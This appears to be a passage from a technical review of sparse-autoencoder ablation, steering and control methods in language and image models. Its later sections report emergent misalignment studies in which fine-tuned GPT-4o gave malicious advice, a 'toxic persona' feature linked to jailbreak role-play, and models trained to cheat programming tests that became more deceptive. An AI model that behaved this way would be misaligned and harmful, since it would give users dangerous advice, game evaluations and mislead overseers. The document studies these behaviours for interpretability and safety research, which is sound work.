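Che and Li first reproduced the steering result with 400 questions about unknown entities. Steering raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%. A language model classified the answers and agreed well with human annotators. The original study had instead searched for typical refusal phrases, which would have put abstention at 92.3% for the same steered answers.

Steering raised the unknown-entity feature's typical strength from about 5 to 118, well above its highest unedited strength of 31.7 on a similar set of 400 questions. These strengths are the SAE's readings before it sets low values to zero. On those 400 questions, Che and Li fixed the strength only at the last token of the name.

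| Strength of the unknown-entity feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of natural values | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 49.0% |

The natural value raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The extreme value raised it by 12 points. The published steering raised it by 46 points, but it also edited the tokens after the name. The number of edited tokens therefore seems to matter as well as the strength.

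A null result at natural values could mean that such edits are too weak to affect anything. To check this, Che and Li fitted a direction to prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. Setting the activation's component along this direction to its average for refusal prompts raised refusals by 29 points (interval 18 to 39). An edit at a single token can therefore have a large effect while staying within the natural range, at least for a different behaviour.

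The known-entity feature was tested by asking about the same entity under a common and a rare name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points.

This is weaker evidence against the feature than it looks, because the whole activation also carries information about which game the name refers to, and the model needs that information to answer correctly. A feature that only indicated that a name is familiar could affect whether the model abstains without supplying any facts.

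### Strengths of the entity features

Che and Li tested known and unknown entities in pairs, using the two published features as well as one direction in each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each direction is the difference between the average activations for unknown and known entities at the last token of the name. Such a direction might capture more of the concept than any one feature if the SAE had split the concept over many features.

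| What they edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

The two published features transfer little of the contrast. The unknown-entity feature differs by an average of only 4.6 units between the paired questions, whereas steering raised it by about 113 units, roughly 25 times as much.

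These estimates are imprecise because there were only 148 pairs. All four intervals for the published features include zero, and the interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34. That feature is therefore unlikely to account for most of the contrast, but it could account for anywhere from none to about a third of it.

The comparison with the Gemma direction is clearer for removal than for installation. The direction's removal score has an interval of 0.46 to 0.77, entirely above the intervals for both features. The model's abstention depends on something at this token that separates known from unknown entities, and neither feature captures most of it. This would be expected if the SAE split the concept across several features, but Che and Li did not test groups of entity features.

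### Why installation and removal disagree

Installation and removal move the feature between the same two values, but on different inputs. Their scores differ only if the feature's effect depends on the rest of the activation. For the agreement features, the two scores are almost equal.

Llama's scores fit the OR rule. Installing the direction raised abstention on known entities from 120 to 280 of 400 questions, close to the 299 for unknown entities. Removing it from unknown entities lowered abstention only from 299 to 287. The direction is nearly sufficient by itself, but the model can also abstain without it.

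Gemma's scores are closer to the AND rule. Removing the direction lowered abstention from 86 to 61 of 148 questions, while installing it raised abstention only from 45 to 56. Abstention seems to require other signals of an unknown entity along with the direction.

However, the difference between Llama and Gemma could arise even if both use the same circuit. Suppose the direction and the rest of the model each add 4 to a score when the entity is unknown and 0 when it is known, and the model abstains when the score exceeds a threshold.

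| Run | Score | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known entity | 0 | answers | answers |
| Known entity, direction installed | 4 | abstains | answers |
| Unknown entity | 8 | abstains | abstains |
| Unknown entity, direction removed | 4 | abstains | answers |

With a threshold of 3, installation scores 1 and removal scores 0. With a threshold of 5, the scores are reversed, although the direction contributes the same amount. The two models might therefore differ mainly in how readily they abstain. A graded measure, such as the probability of starting an answer with a refusal, would help distinguish these explanations.

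In Llama, rescue restored only 13 of the 50 abstentions lost to the earlier edit, which is a problem for a simple OR account. If the direction were one of several interchangeable copies, restoring it should have repaired most of the damage. The earlier edit, at layer 12, probably also affects the answer by routes that the direction at layer 15 cannot replace. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the models could also be compensating, making Llama's removal effect and both models' rescue effects look too small.

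### What patching and ablation measure

Ablation usually sets part of a model to a fixed value, while patching replaces it with its value from another input. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that the two methods measure different quantities.

In his simplified model, several parts each add a vector to the residual stream, and a linear function turns the sum into a score whose sign determines the decision. Let α(x) be the size of one part's contribution on input x, and let β be the effect of one unit of it on the score. The score on input B then changes as follows:

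patching the part from A into B: β(α(A) − α(B))

ablating the part on B: −βα(B)

Patching depends on how much the part differs between the inputs, while ablation depends only on its level on B. Neither quantity limits the other.

Suppose input B has a score of −1, and each of two parts contributes −0.5 on B and 1 on A. Patching either part from A raises the score to 0.5, which reverses the decision. Ablating either part raises the score only to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. Each part is therefore sufficient to change the decision but not necessary for it, even though neither compensates for the other. Ablation can also have a larger effect than patching. A part that contributes 10 on A and 9 on B changes the score by 1 when patched and by 9 when ablated.

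Khemais also trained small transformers on an artificial look-up task in which a marker shows whether the displayed key is the real one or a disguised one. In one of them, patching the output of a single MLP changed the answer on 17 of 20 test pairs. Ablating the corresponding weights broke 43% of answers in the format that patching had changed but left 57% correct, so the two tests partly disagree.

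The theorem does not explain the asymmetries in Llama and Gemma. Installing and removing a feature both swap between the same two values, so in the theorem's model they would move the score by equal amounts in opposite directions. Their effects on the decision could differ in size only because of a threshold or an interaction. The theorem is more relevant to the study by Ferrando and colleagues, which edited the weights to delete a direction. That deletion can have a large effect even if installing the feature's natural value has a small one. The theorem also assumes that ablating one part leaves the contributions of the others unchanged, which is often untrue in a real network.

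### How the value is written and which tokens are edited

After choosing a feature and its new value, an experimenter still has to choose how to change the activation. Che and Li compared two ways of editing the agreement features. The decoder update multiplies the change in each feature's strength by the feature's direction and adds the result to the activation. Because features overlap, the strengths an SAE computes from the edited activation may differ from the intended ones. The encoder-constrained update instead searches for a change that makes the computed strengths match the intended ones almost exactly.

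| Update | Installation | Removal | Rescue | Right verb after installation | Average error in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 | 229 of 232 | 0.60 |
| Encoder-constrained | 0.799 | 0.981 | 0.560 | 230 of 232 | 1.48 |

The update that came closer to the requested strengths reproduced the behaviour less well. Later layers take the residual stream as input rather than the SAE's measurements of it, so an activation can have the right measured strengths and still differ from the natural one in ways that affect those layers. Both updates produced the right verb on almost every pair, so counting correct verbs would not have revealed the difference.

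The choice of tokens had a larger effect. Che and Li used the refusal direction from their earlier check to compare three ways of weakening refusals on 100 prompts.

| Edit | Where | Change in refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set to the average for prompts the model answers | One layer, one token | −6 |
| Set to zero | One layer, one token | −5 |
| Remove the direction | All layers and tokens | −45 |

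Installing the refusal value at that one layer and token had raised refusals by 29 points. Installing it in one place can therefore trigger a refusal, but preventing a refusal requires removing the direction from many places.

The same may be true of the unknown-entity feature. Ferrando and colleagues removed its direction from the whole model, while Che and Li changed the feature at one token in one layer. The removal score of 0.07 does not contradict the earlier finding, because Che and Li did not repeat the wider removal for this feature.

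### The dispute over steering as evidence

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, recommend steering over ablation. They studied features that distinguish the default assistant voice of Gemma 3 4B from characters the model plays or writes about. They argue that ablating one feature can produce a false negative because the SAE may split a concept over several features, or the model may recover the same information from another token. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they believed it was tied to. Steering, they argue, adds a signal that such redundancy cannot hide.

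The refusal results show that the problem they describe is real. But the preliminary check supports their conclusion only if the features produce those behaviours in the unedited model. If the evidence for this came from steering, a failed ablation could equally mean that the model doesn't normally use the feature.

Che and Li's distinction between control and use applies to this paper, though they do not discuss it. A strong enough edit can change behaviour through later computations that the feature's natural values never affect. Danilov and colleagues steered with twice a feature's peak strength, in both directions and at every token. The negative direction has no natural counterpart, because an SAE never gives a feature a strength below zero. They acknowledge that steering takes the model away from its normal activations, and say that the features they single out for immersive role-play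 should not be read as necessary or sufficient for it. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which is more favourable to steering, also concedes that changing a behaviour does not prove that the underlying reasoning has been captured.

The random-direction control of Danilov and colleagues shows that strong steering easily has some effect. They steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 86 of the 150 produced a change consistent enough to pass their filter. None of these made other speakers behave like the assistant, whereas 15 of 529 real features did. If random directions had this effect as often as real features in the same layer, we would expect to see it in three or four of them. Finding none is moderate evidence that the effect is specific to those features, but not that the model uses them without steering.

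Steering along a direction that tracks a concept can also fail to produce the related behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that perfectly separates invented entities from real ones from layer 5 onward but barely steers the model. Pushing along it made fabrication worse, apparently because it strengthened the copying of the entity's name. A separate refusal direction steered the model but detected invented entities poorly. Rotating the detection direction by 15° towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% in a harder test.

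Redundancy could also explain Che and Li's low removal scores for the two published features, because other features or tokens may carry the same information. Without a rescue test, the true dependence could be higher than these scores suggest. But OR redundancy cannot explain the low installation scores, because any one copy would then be enough to produce abstention.

Feature splitting could explain these results. If ten features each supplied a tenth of the signal, installing or removing any one would have little effect. Installing and removing the whole group at natural values would test this without pushing any feature to an extreme. Che and Li cite a 2026 workshop paper by Vicentino in which steering one feature in another model, Qwen, did not improve the model's calibration, but ablating several increased hallucination.

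## True-or-false answers: choosing features and controls

Ablating almost any active part of a model changes some of its answers. Before attributing the change to particular features, an experimenter has to compare it with the effect of ablating other features. The result depends on how the experimenter chose the features and how closely the comparison features resemble them.

### Two rankings of the same features

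*Decodability is Not Causality* gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B factual statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and similar subjects, and told it to answer each one incorrectly with "True" or "False". The model often failed to comply. On a sample of 800 statements, it answered "True" 710 times and gave the correct answer 40% of the time.

A published linear probe separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly in this model's activations at layer 20. The researchers wanted to know which of the 16,384 SAE features at that layer the model uses to answer, and whether the probe could help find them. They ranked the features in two ways.

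- The probe ranking orders features by |w · d|, where w is the probe's direction and d is the feature's. It measures how far a feature would move the probe's score per unit of strength.
- The gradient ranking orders features by how fast the model's answer changes with the feature's strength. The answer is measured by the margin, the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False", and the size of the gradient is averaged over prompts.

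The two top-16 lists had only 2 features in common, and the two top-200 lists had 22. Chance would give about 0.02 and 2.4.

The researchers then formed three sets of equal size. Shared features were near the top of both rankings, probe-only features were near the top of the probe ranking alone, and random features came from the rest of the dictionary. They subtracted each set's contribution from the activation, kept the error term, and counted how many answers flipped. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

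They also compared other ways of choosing 16 features. One was a mask fitted to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible. Unlike the two rankings, the mask depends on how strongly each feature is active.

| 16 features chosen by | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Both rankings (shared) | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
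| Gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chance | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Projecting out the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the model's behaviour. But the features most closely aligned with it mainly changed the probe's score.

The mask works because subtracting a feature with strength zero changes nothing, whatever its direction. It is less clear why the shared set works. The researchers suggest that its features are both active and aligned with the probe, but neither ranking uses a feature's strength. Ablating the shared features removed 5.7% of the activation's length on average, compared with 13.9% for the top of the probe ranking, so the size of the edit cannot explain why the shared features flipped more answers.

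A probe can guide the choice of features only if the SAE captures the information the probe uses. The researchers tried the same method on a Qwen3-8B probe that detects code written to cheat visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin, leaving 74% in the error term. Ablating the 50 features that a fitted mask ranked highest changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations but only 2.1% on the original ones.

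### Why the effect peaks and then falls

Removing more of the shared features sometimes flipped fewer answers. The researchers removed the features cumulatively, starting with the most important. The share of flipped answers peaked at 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, which was lower than the share with only 16 removed.

The average margin in favour of "True" explains the reversal. The researchers treat this margin as the model's confidence in its answers, although an appendix labels it the probe's margin. It started at 2.28, fell to 0.10 after 96 features were removed, and rose to 1.87 after 126. The first 96 features had together added about 2.2 points to the margin. The last 30 had supported "False", so removing them restored about 1.8 points.

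Both rankings use absolute values, which discard the sign. A feature that promotes "True" and one that promotes "False" can therefore rank equally high, and the effects of ablating them can cancel when they are ablated together. General damage is a less likely explanation for the fall, because the average absolute margin stayed between 1.7 and 2.8 throughout. A researcher who had tested only the full set of 126 would have greatly underestimated the effects of some features in it.

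### A push towards "False"

Ablating 16 shared features on the sample of 800 statements changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This is partly because the model rarely answered "False" before the ablation, but the rates also differed: 12% of the original "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the original "False" answers.

Accuracy fell from 40% to 33% after the ablation. If the ablation had deleted the model's knowledge of which statements were true, its answers should no longer have depended on the facts, and accuracy on a balanced set of statements should have moved towards 50%. The drop fits a push towards "False" that overturns answers with a small margin. The researchers also describe the effect as control over the output and say that it does not restore honesty.

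The push may still be related to truth. The drop in accuracy implies that 74 of the 90 flips turned a right answer into a wrong one, so at least 70 of the 86 changes from "True" to "False" were on true statements. The features might be active mainly on true statements, in which case they carry the fact. Or they might support "True" on every statement, and answers to true statements might flip more easily because the instruction to lie already pulls them towards "False". Comparing the average change in margin on true and false statements would help distinguish these explanations.

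The flip rate also varied by subject. In a sample balanced across twelve categories, the ablation flipped 24% of answers about Spanish–English translations and none about animal classes. The researchers suggest that the model's margins on animal classes were too large for a small ablation to overcome.

They also checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" after every ablation, and it always did. This check can detect a model that has stopped giving sensible answers, but not a bias towards one of the two answers.

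### Controls that are as active as the chosen features

The random sets in the truth experiment matched the shared sets only in size. Most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so these random sets are a weak control. If 100 of the 16,384 features are active, a random set of 16 contains an active feature only about one time in ten. Otherwise, the ablation subtracts nothing. Ablating the random sets hardly changed the model's next-token probabilities, which fits this explanation. The 1% flip rate is therefore weak evidence of what ablating 16 active but irrelevant features would do.

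*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses a stricter control. The researchers looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that support four kinds of in-context task, including repeating the word that followed an earlier sequence of random words and applying a rule about invented categories. They selected features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of a task's examples and similarly consistent across different groups of prompts. This method finds features that are nearly always active during the task, whether or not the model uses them.

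They then ablated each selected set and kept the error term. For every set they also ablated 20 control sets of the same size, made of other features with similar frequency and average strength. The unedited model had answered all the test examples correctly.

| Task | SAE type | Features ablated | Accuracy, selected set | Accuracy, matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying after a repeated sequence | ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
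| Translation | TopK | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |
| Applying an invented rule | TopK | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Applying an invented rule | Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

Ablating the selected features reduced performance more than ablating their controls in all twelve combinations of four tasks and three SAE types. The drops for the selected features ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, while the controls caused average drops of 1.3 to 7.9 points. In the first row of the table, the loss was 4.3 points for the selected features and 1.7 for the controls. Without matched controls, a researcher might have attributed the whole 4.3-point loss to the selected features.

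The researchers ablated the features in each set together, so they do not conclude that each selected feature is necessary. Ablating just one or two might have caused most of the loss, and some of the others might have duplicated one another or contributed nothing.

### Controls that change the activation by the same amount

Ablating features with the same average strength can still produce edits of different sizes on a particular input, or edits at places where the model is unusually fragile. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares each ablation with a control edit of the same size at the same place. The study ablated whole blocks of image classifiers rather than SAE features, but the same reasoning applies.

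MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Kousar and Zia replaced one block's output with its average, which changes the residual stream by a vector Δ. As a control, they instead added Δ with its coordinates shuffled. If Δ is (3, 0, −1), the shuffled version might be (0, −1, 3). The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but is no longer related to what the block computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled one, the difference reflects the content of the block's output.

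In the smallest MambaVision model, the most damaging ablation in any one block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points, but shuffled versions of it lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. Without this control, that block would have looked like the most important in the model. Averaged over all twelve blocks, the real and shuffled ablations differed by only 0.016 points, and the 90% interval for the extra damage from content was −0.044 to 0.016. Most of the measured damage therefore depended on the size and location of the edit.

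The test did detect an effect of content in two image models without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, where some real ablations did up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more damage, respectively, than their shuffled versions. The contrast with MambaVision is partly due to scale, because single ablations in the smallest MambaVision did 0.34 points of damage on average, compared with 2.1 in DeiT-Small and 1.7 in Swin-T. Relative to the total damage, the effect of content in this MambaVision was about as large as in Swin-T and much smaller than in DeiT-Small.

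Content mattered much more when Kousar and Zia ablated blocks in groups. Ablating all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from ablating each block alone. Shuffled edits to the same blocks lowered it by 7.8 points, even when every block in a stage used the same shuffle so that the edits still reinforced one another. A size-matched control can therefore show that a single ablation reveals little about a block's content, but that content may still be important.

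Shuffling can also make a control too harsh or too mild. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled edit caused a 10.1-point drop, compared with 1.4 points for the real edit. This may be because shuffling can move large values into coordinates that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second control that flips the signs of random coordinates but keeps their sizes the same, and it gave similar results in MambaVision.

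For SAE features, the opposite problem is more likely. Almost any real feature would seem special compared with a random direction, because later layers may hardly respond to a random direction, as the dispute over SAE errors in GPT-2 showed. A more demanding control would subtract other active features, scaled so that the edit has the same length. Even this control would not correct for differences in how sensitive later layers are to each direction, and Kousar and Zia point out that their own test counts such sensitivity as content.

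### What scores based on activations can predict

Researchers often select features by how their strengths vary with a behaviour across ordinary prompts, using scores such as correlations, differences between averages, or probe weights. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores do not in general determine even the direction of an ablation's effect.

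The proof depends on the difference between natural activations and those produced by an edit. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, that are equal on every natural prompt. Three models compute their outputs from this activation in different ways.

| Output | On natural prompts | Effect of adding 1 to h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | h₁ | +1 |
| h₂ | h₁ | 0 |
| 2h₂ − h₁ | h₁ | −1 |

All three models behave identically on natural prompts, so every score computed from activations and outputs is the same for all of them. A probe on h₁ would predict an effect of +1 for each model. The edit changes h₁ without changing h₂, which never happens naturally, so the data don't show what the model would then do.

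Guo and colleagues prove this for a broad class of models, whenever the average edit moves activations in a direction that the differences between natural activations do not cover. The result concerns the size and sign of the first-order effect, the effect estimated from the gradient. A researcher with access to the model's weights can still find the effect by calculating the gradient or running the ablation.

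Zero ablation adds another difficulty, since the size of the edit varies from prompt to prompt. If z is a feature's strength and g is the gradient of the output along its direction, zeroing the feature has an average first-order effect of

−E[zg] = −E[z]E[g] − cov(z, g)

For a feature active at several tokens, the effects at each token add up. The covariance, cov(z, g), is positive when the output is more sensitive to the feature on prompts where the feature is stronger. Suppose a feature has strength 8 on one prompt and 0 on three others, with a gradient of 1 on the first prompt and −1 on the rest. Zeroing the feature lowers the first output by 8 and leaves the others unchanged, for an average fall of 2. The average strength is 2 and the average gradient is −0.5, so an estimate from these averages alone would be a rise of 1. The covariance of 3 accounts for the difference.

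The gradient ranking in the truth experiment has a related weakness. It averages the size of the gradient over all prompts, including those where the feature is inactive. A feature can therefore rank high even if ablating it would do almost nothing, which may partly explain why ablating the top-ranked features flipped only 5.4% of answers.

The token at which a score is measured also matters. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect from ablating a feature that is active only at earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models, about 30% to 37% of the features selected by one statistical method had an appreciable estimated effect even though the probe predicted almost none. Most of these features were never active at the last token.

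Guo and colleagues compared the gradient's and the probe's predictions with actual ablations in four models, on tasks such as recalling capitals and doing simple sums. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe could score below 50% because a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by the statistical method hardly changed this probability, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

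Guo and colleagues also used each method to select up to ten features per task and ablated them on new prompts. In every combination of model and task, sets selected by estimated effect changed the output more than sets selected by correlation, rank tests or probe weights. They also changed the output more than sets selected by the statistical method in three of the four models. Choosing features by their predicted effect makes a large effect likely, so the test needs new prompts. Guo and colleagues leave open whether any selected feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

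### Repeating an ablation with a second SAE

The truth experiment was repeated with five random seeds, which changed the data samples but not the SAE. An SAE retrained from a different random starting point learns a partly different dictionary, and ablating what looks like the same feature may have a different effect.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how often the effect is the same. The experiments used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn a picture into one vector for each small patch. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and paired each feature with a partner in another SAE, choosing the pairs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then ablated the feature and its partner separately and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output, δ and δ′:

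error = ‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

Both sums of squares run over all patches and test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a partner whose ablation changes the output in the same direction but by half as much has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes.

| Setting | Average active features | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Features that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
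| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

Chance agreement does not explain the passes. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random directions, and none passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained features. The share of passes was lowest where the most features were active at once, but the settings also differ in other ways.

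In the first setting, 512 pairs had fairly similar directions, both for adding a feature to the activation and for detecting it, but 208 of them still failed. Two features can have the same direction and be active on different parts of an image. If their directions are identical and their overall strengths equal, but the cosine similarity between their patterns of strength across patches is only 0.8, the error between their contributions at the edited layer is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

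Li also tested whether the second SAE had split a feature into several parts. A weighted combination of all that SAE's features, fitted to reproduce the first feature's contribution, passed only slightly more often than the single partner (345, 1,104 and 1,852 passes in the three settings), so splitting explains few of the failures.

Comparing the contributions at the edited layer is much faster than running the later layers, and it predicted the result of the full test incorrectly for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. But it can miss small differences that later layers amplify. One pair had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output on a fresh set of images.

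These rates come from image encoders and may not hold for language models. The first ablation's effect is still real after a failed match, because the model did respond to the loss of that direction. But the conclusion applies only to a feature of one SAE until a researcher finds the same effect with another.

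## Misaligned behaviour and test awareness in large commercial models

Developers of commercial models also edit features when they assess safety. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes versions of GPT-4o that gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. Strengthening a single feature brought the share of such answers below 1% in every version. Six months earlier, OpenAI had reduced the same behaviour by weakening a different feature. Neither result alone proves that the edited feature caused the behaviour, because a behaviour can stop for reasons unrelated to how it started.

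### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o became malicious on unrelated topics after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice in one field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

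To measure misalignment, the researchers asked each model 44 open-ended questions. A second model graded the answers for malice from 1 to 5, and answers graded 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. If an answer was incoherent, the researchers had the model answer again, so that garbled text would not count as malice.

### Choosing ten features from 2.1 million

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of the base model underlying GPT-4o. It has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on each token. They narrowed these down in four steps:

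1. They compared each feature's average strength on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most across nine misaligned models.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation at every token.
3. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%.
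4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

The top feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds strongly to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who follows no rules. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

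In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI then subtracted a multiple of each feature's direction from the misaligned models' activations, which reduced misalignment. It reports that subtracting the toxic persona direction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. It concludes that the feature "plays a causal role in misaligned behavior".

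Step 2 also serves as a control, because all 1,000 features received an edit of the same length in the same place. The ten therefore did not stand out merely because steering disturbs the model. The researchers picked the ten for their effect on the original model, so the measured size of that effect is probably somewhat exaggerated. The fall in misalignment in the fine-tuned models is better evidence, because the researchers did not use it to choose the features.

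### Why subtracting past zero is not ablation

Zero ablation removes only what a feature contributes at each token. Negative steering subtracts the same vector at every token, however active the feature is there, so it can push the activation past the point where the feature is absent.

The size of the edit makes this likely here. If a token's 64 active features were equally strong and at right angles to each other, each would be 1/√64, or an eighth, as long as their sum. A steering vector of 0.4 is about three times that. Features actually vary in strength, so the feature may sometimes exceed 0.4, but any subtraction takes it below zero at tokens where it is inactive.

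Suppose a typical activation has length 100, and a model gives a malicious answer when a certain score exceeds 20. In two models, the toxic persona feature adds 12 to the score, but the total added by everything else differs between them.

| | Feature | Everything else | Score | After zero ablation | After subtracting 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 15 | 27 | 15 | −13 |
| Model B | 12 | 27 | 39 | 27 | −1 |

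Model A needs the feature to give a malicious answer, but model B can give one without it. Zero ablation distinguishes them because it stops malicious answers only in model A. Negative steering that subtracts 40 stops them in both models, because it cancels contributions unrelated to the feature. Successful negative steering is therefore weak evidence that a feature is necessary.

Subtraction is more informative when it fails to remove all the misalignment. If it takes the feature to zero or below and some misalignment remains, the model can evidently produce that misalignment without the feature. The model trained on bad legal advice may be an example, although the 10% limit on incoherence also restricted how strongly the researchers could subtract the feature.

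Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted a smaller model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it from several misaligned models made them more aligned. The ablation is more direct evidence than negative steering that a direction is necessary for misalignment, but it does not settle the role of the toxic persona feature, because an average difference can combine many features.

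*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the steering tests to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It again steers at every token, upwards in aligned models and downwards in misaligned ones. It defines the best steering strength as the one that produces the most misalignment with at most 10% incoherence, which favours large effects. Because these models' weights are public, other researchers could also run the zero ablation.

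### When the feature and the behaviour come apart

The OpenAI researchers also tracked the toxic persona feature across different kinds of training. They did not use steering in these comparisons, so the feature stayed at strengths the models produce by themselves.

Some evidence suggests that the toxic persona feature helps cause misalignment. Among the models fine-tuned on synthetic advice and code, the increase in the feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Steering the original model towards the feature also lowered its prediction loss on every dataset of bad advice and raised it on almost every dataset of good advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore favours strengthening the feature, even though each dataset covers a single field.

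In other cases the feature rose without the behaviour:

- With only 5% bad examples in the training data, the feature was already clearly stronger, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.
- GPT-4o models trained to cheat on programming tests had a stronger feature than models trained not to cheat, yet also scored zero. They did become more deceptive on other tests.
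- Further training on correct health advice lowered misalignment in the insecure-code model to 0.5%, but the feature did not return to its original level.

A moderate rise in the feature is therefore not sufficient for misalignment, as measured by the 44 questions. The model might need a larger rise, or the feature might work only in combination with others. OpenAI suggests a practical use for the first two cases, as an early warning that training is going wrong. A warning sign can be useful if it predicts the behaviour, even if it doesn't cause it.

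Some models trained on answers written by people, including harmless answers, gave responses that the grader marked as misaligned even though the toxic persona feature was hardly active. The researchers think this is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment, because these models were often incoherent as well. If they are right, the feature may still be important for emergent misalignment, but it is not necessary for every response that the grader marks as misaligned.

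No single feature explains the whole pattern either. Steering with the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any one feature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their understanding of how the features relate to behaviour is limited, and suggest that circuits may be needed to explain it.

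They also describe their case as easy because they already knew what behaviour to look for, a model could grade it, and fine-tuning was brief enough for an SAE trained on the base model to remain useful. OpenAI reports that steering strong enough to cause misalignment sometimes produced answers that were incoherent or ended abruptly, and compares the method to a "blunt instrument".

### Strengthening a feature that fine-tuning had weakened

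The December experiment used the same SAE but started with the 1,000 features that had weakened most after training on bad advice. OpenAI added each one back to the misaligned models, again at 0.4 times the length of a typical activation and at every token.

Several of these features reduced misalignment, and the one that had weakened most worked best. It lowered both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas the other successful features made answers less coherent. This feature is active on explanatory and instructional text on web pages. It is strongest in chats at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, so OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

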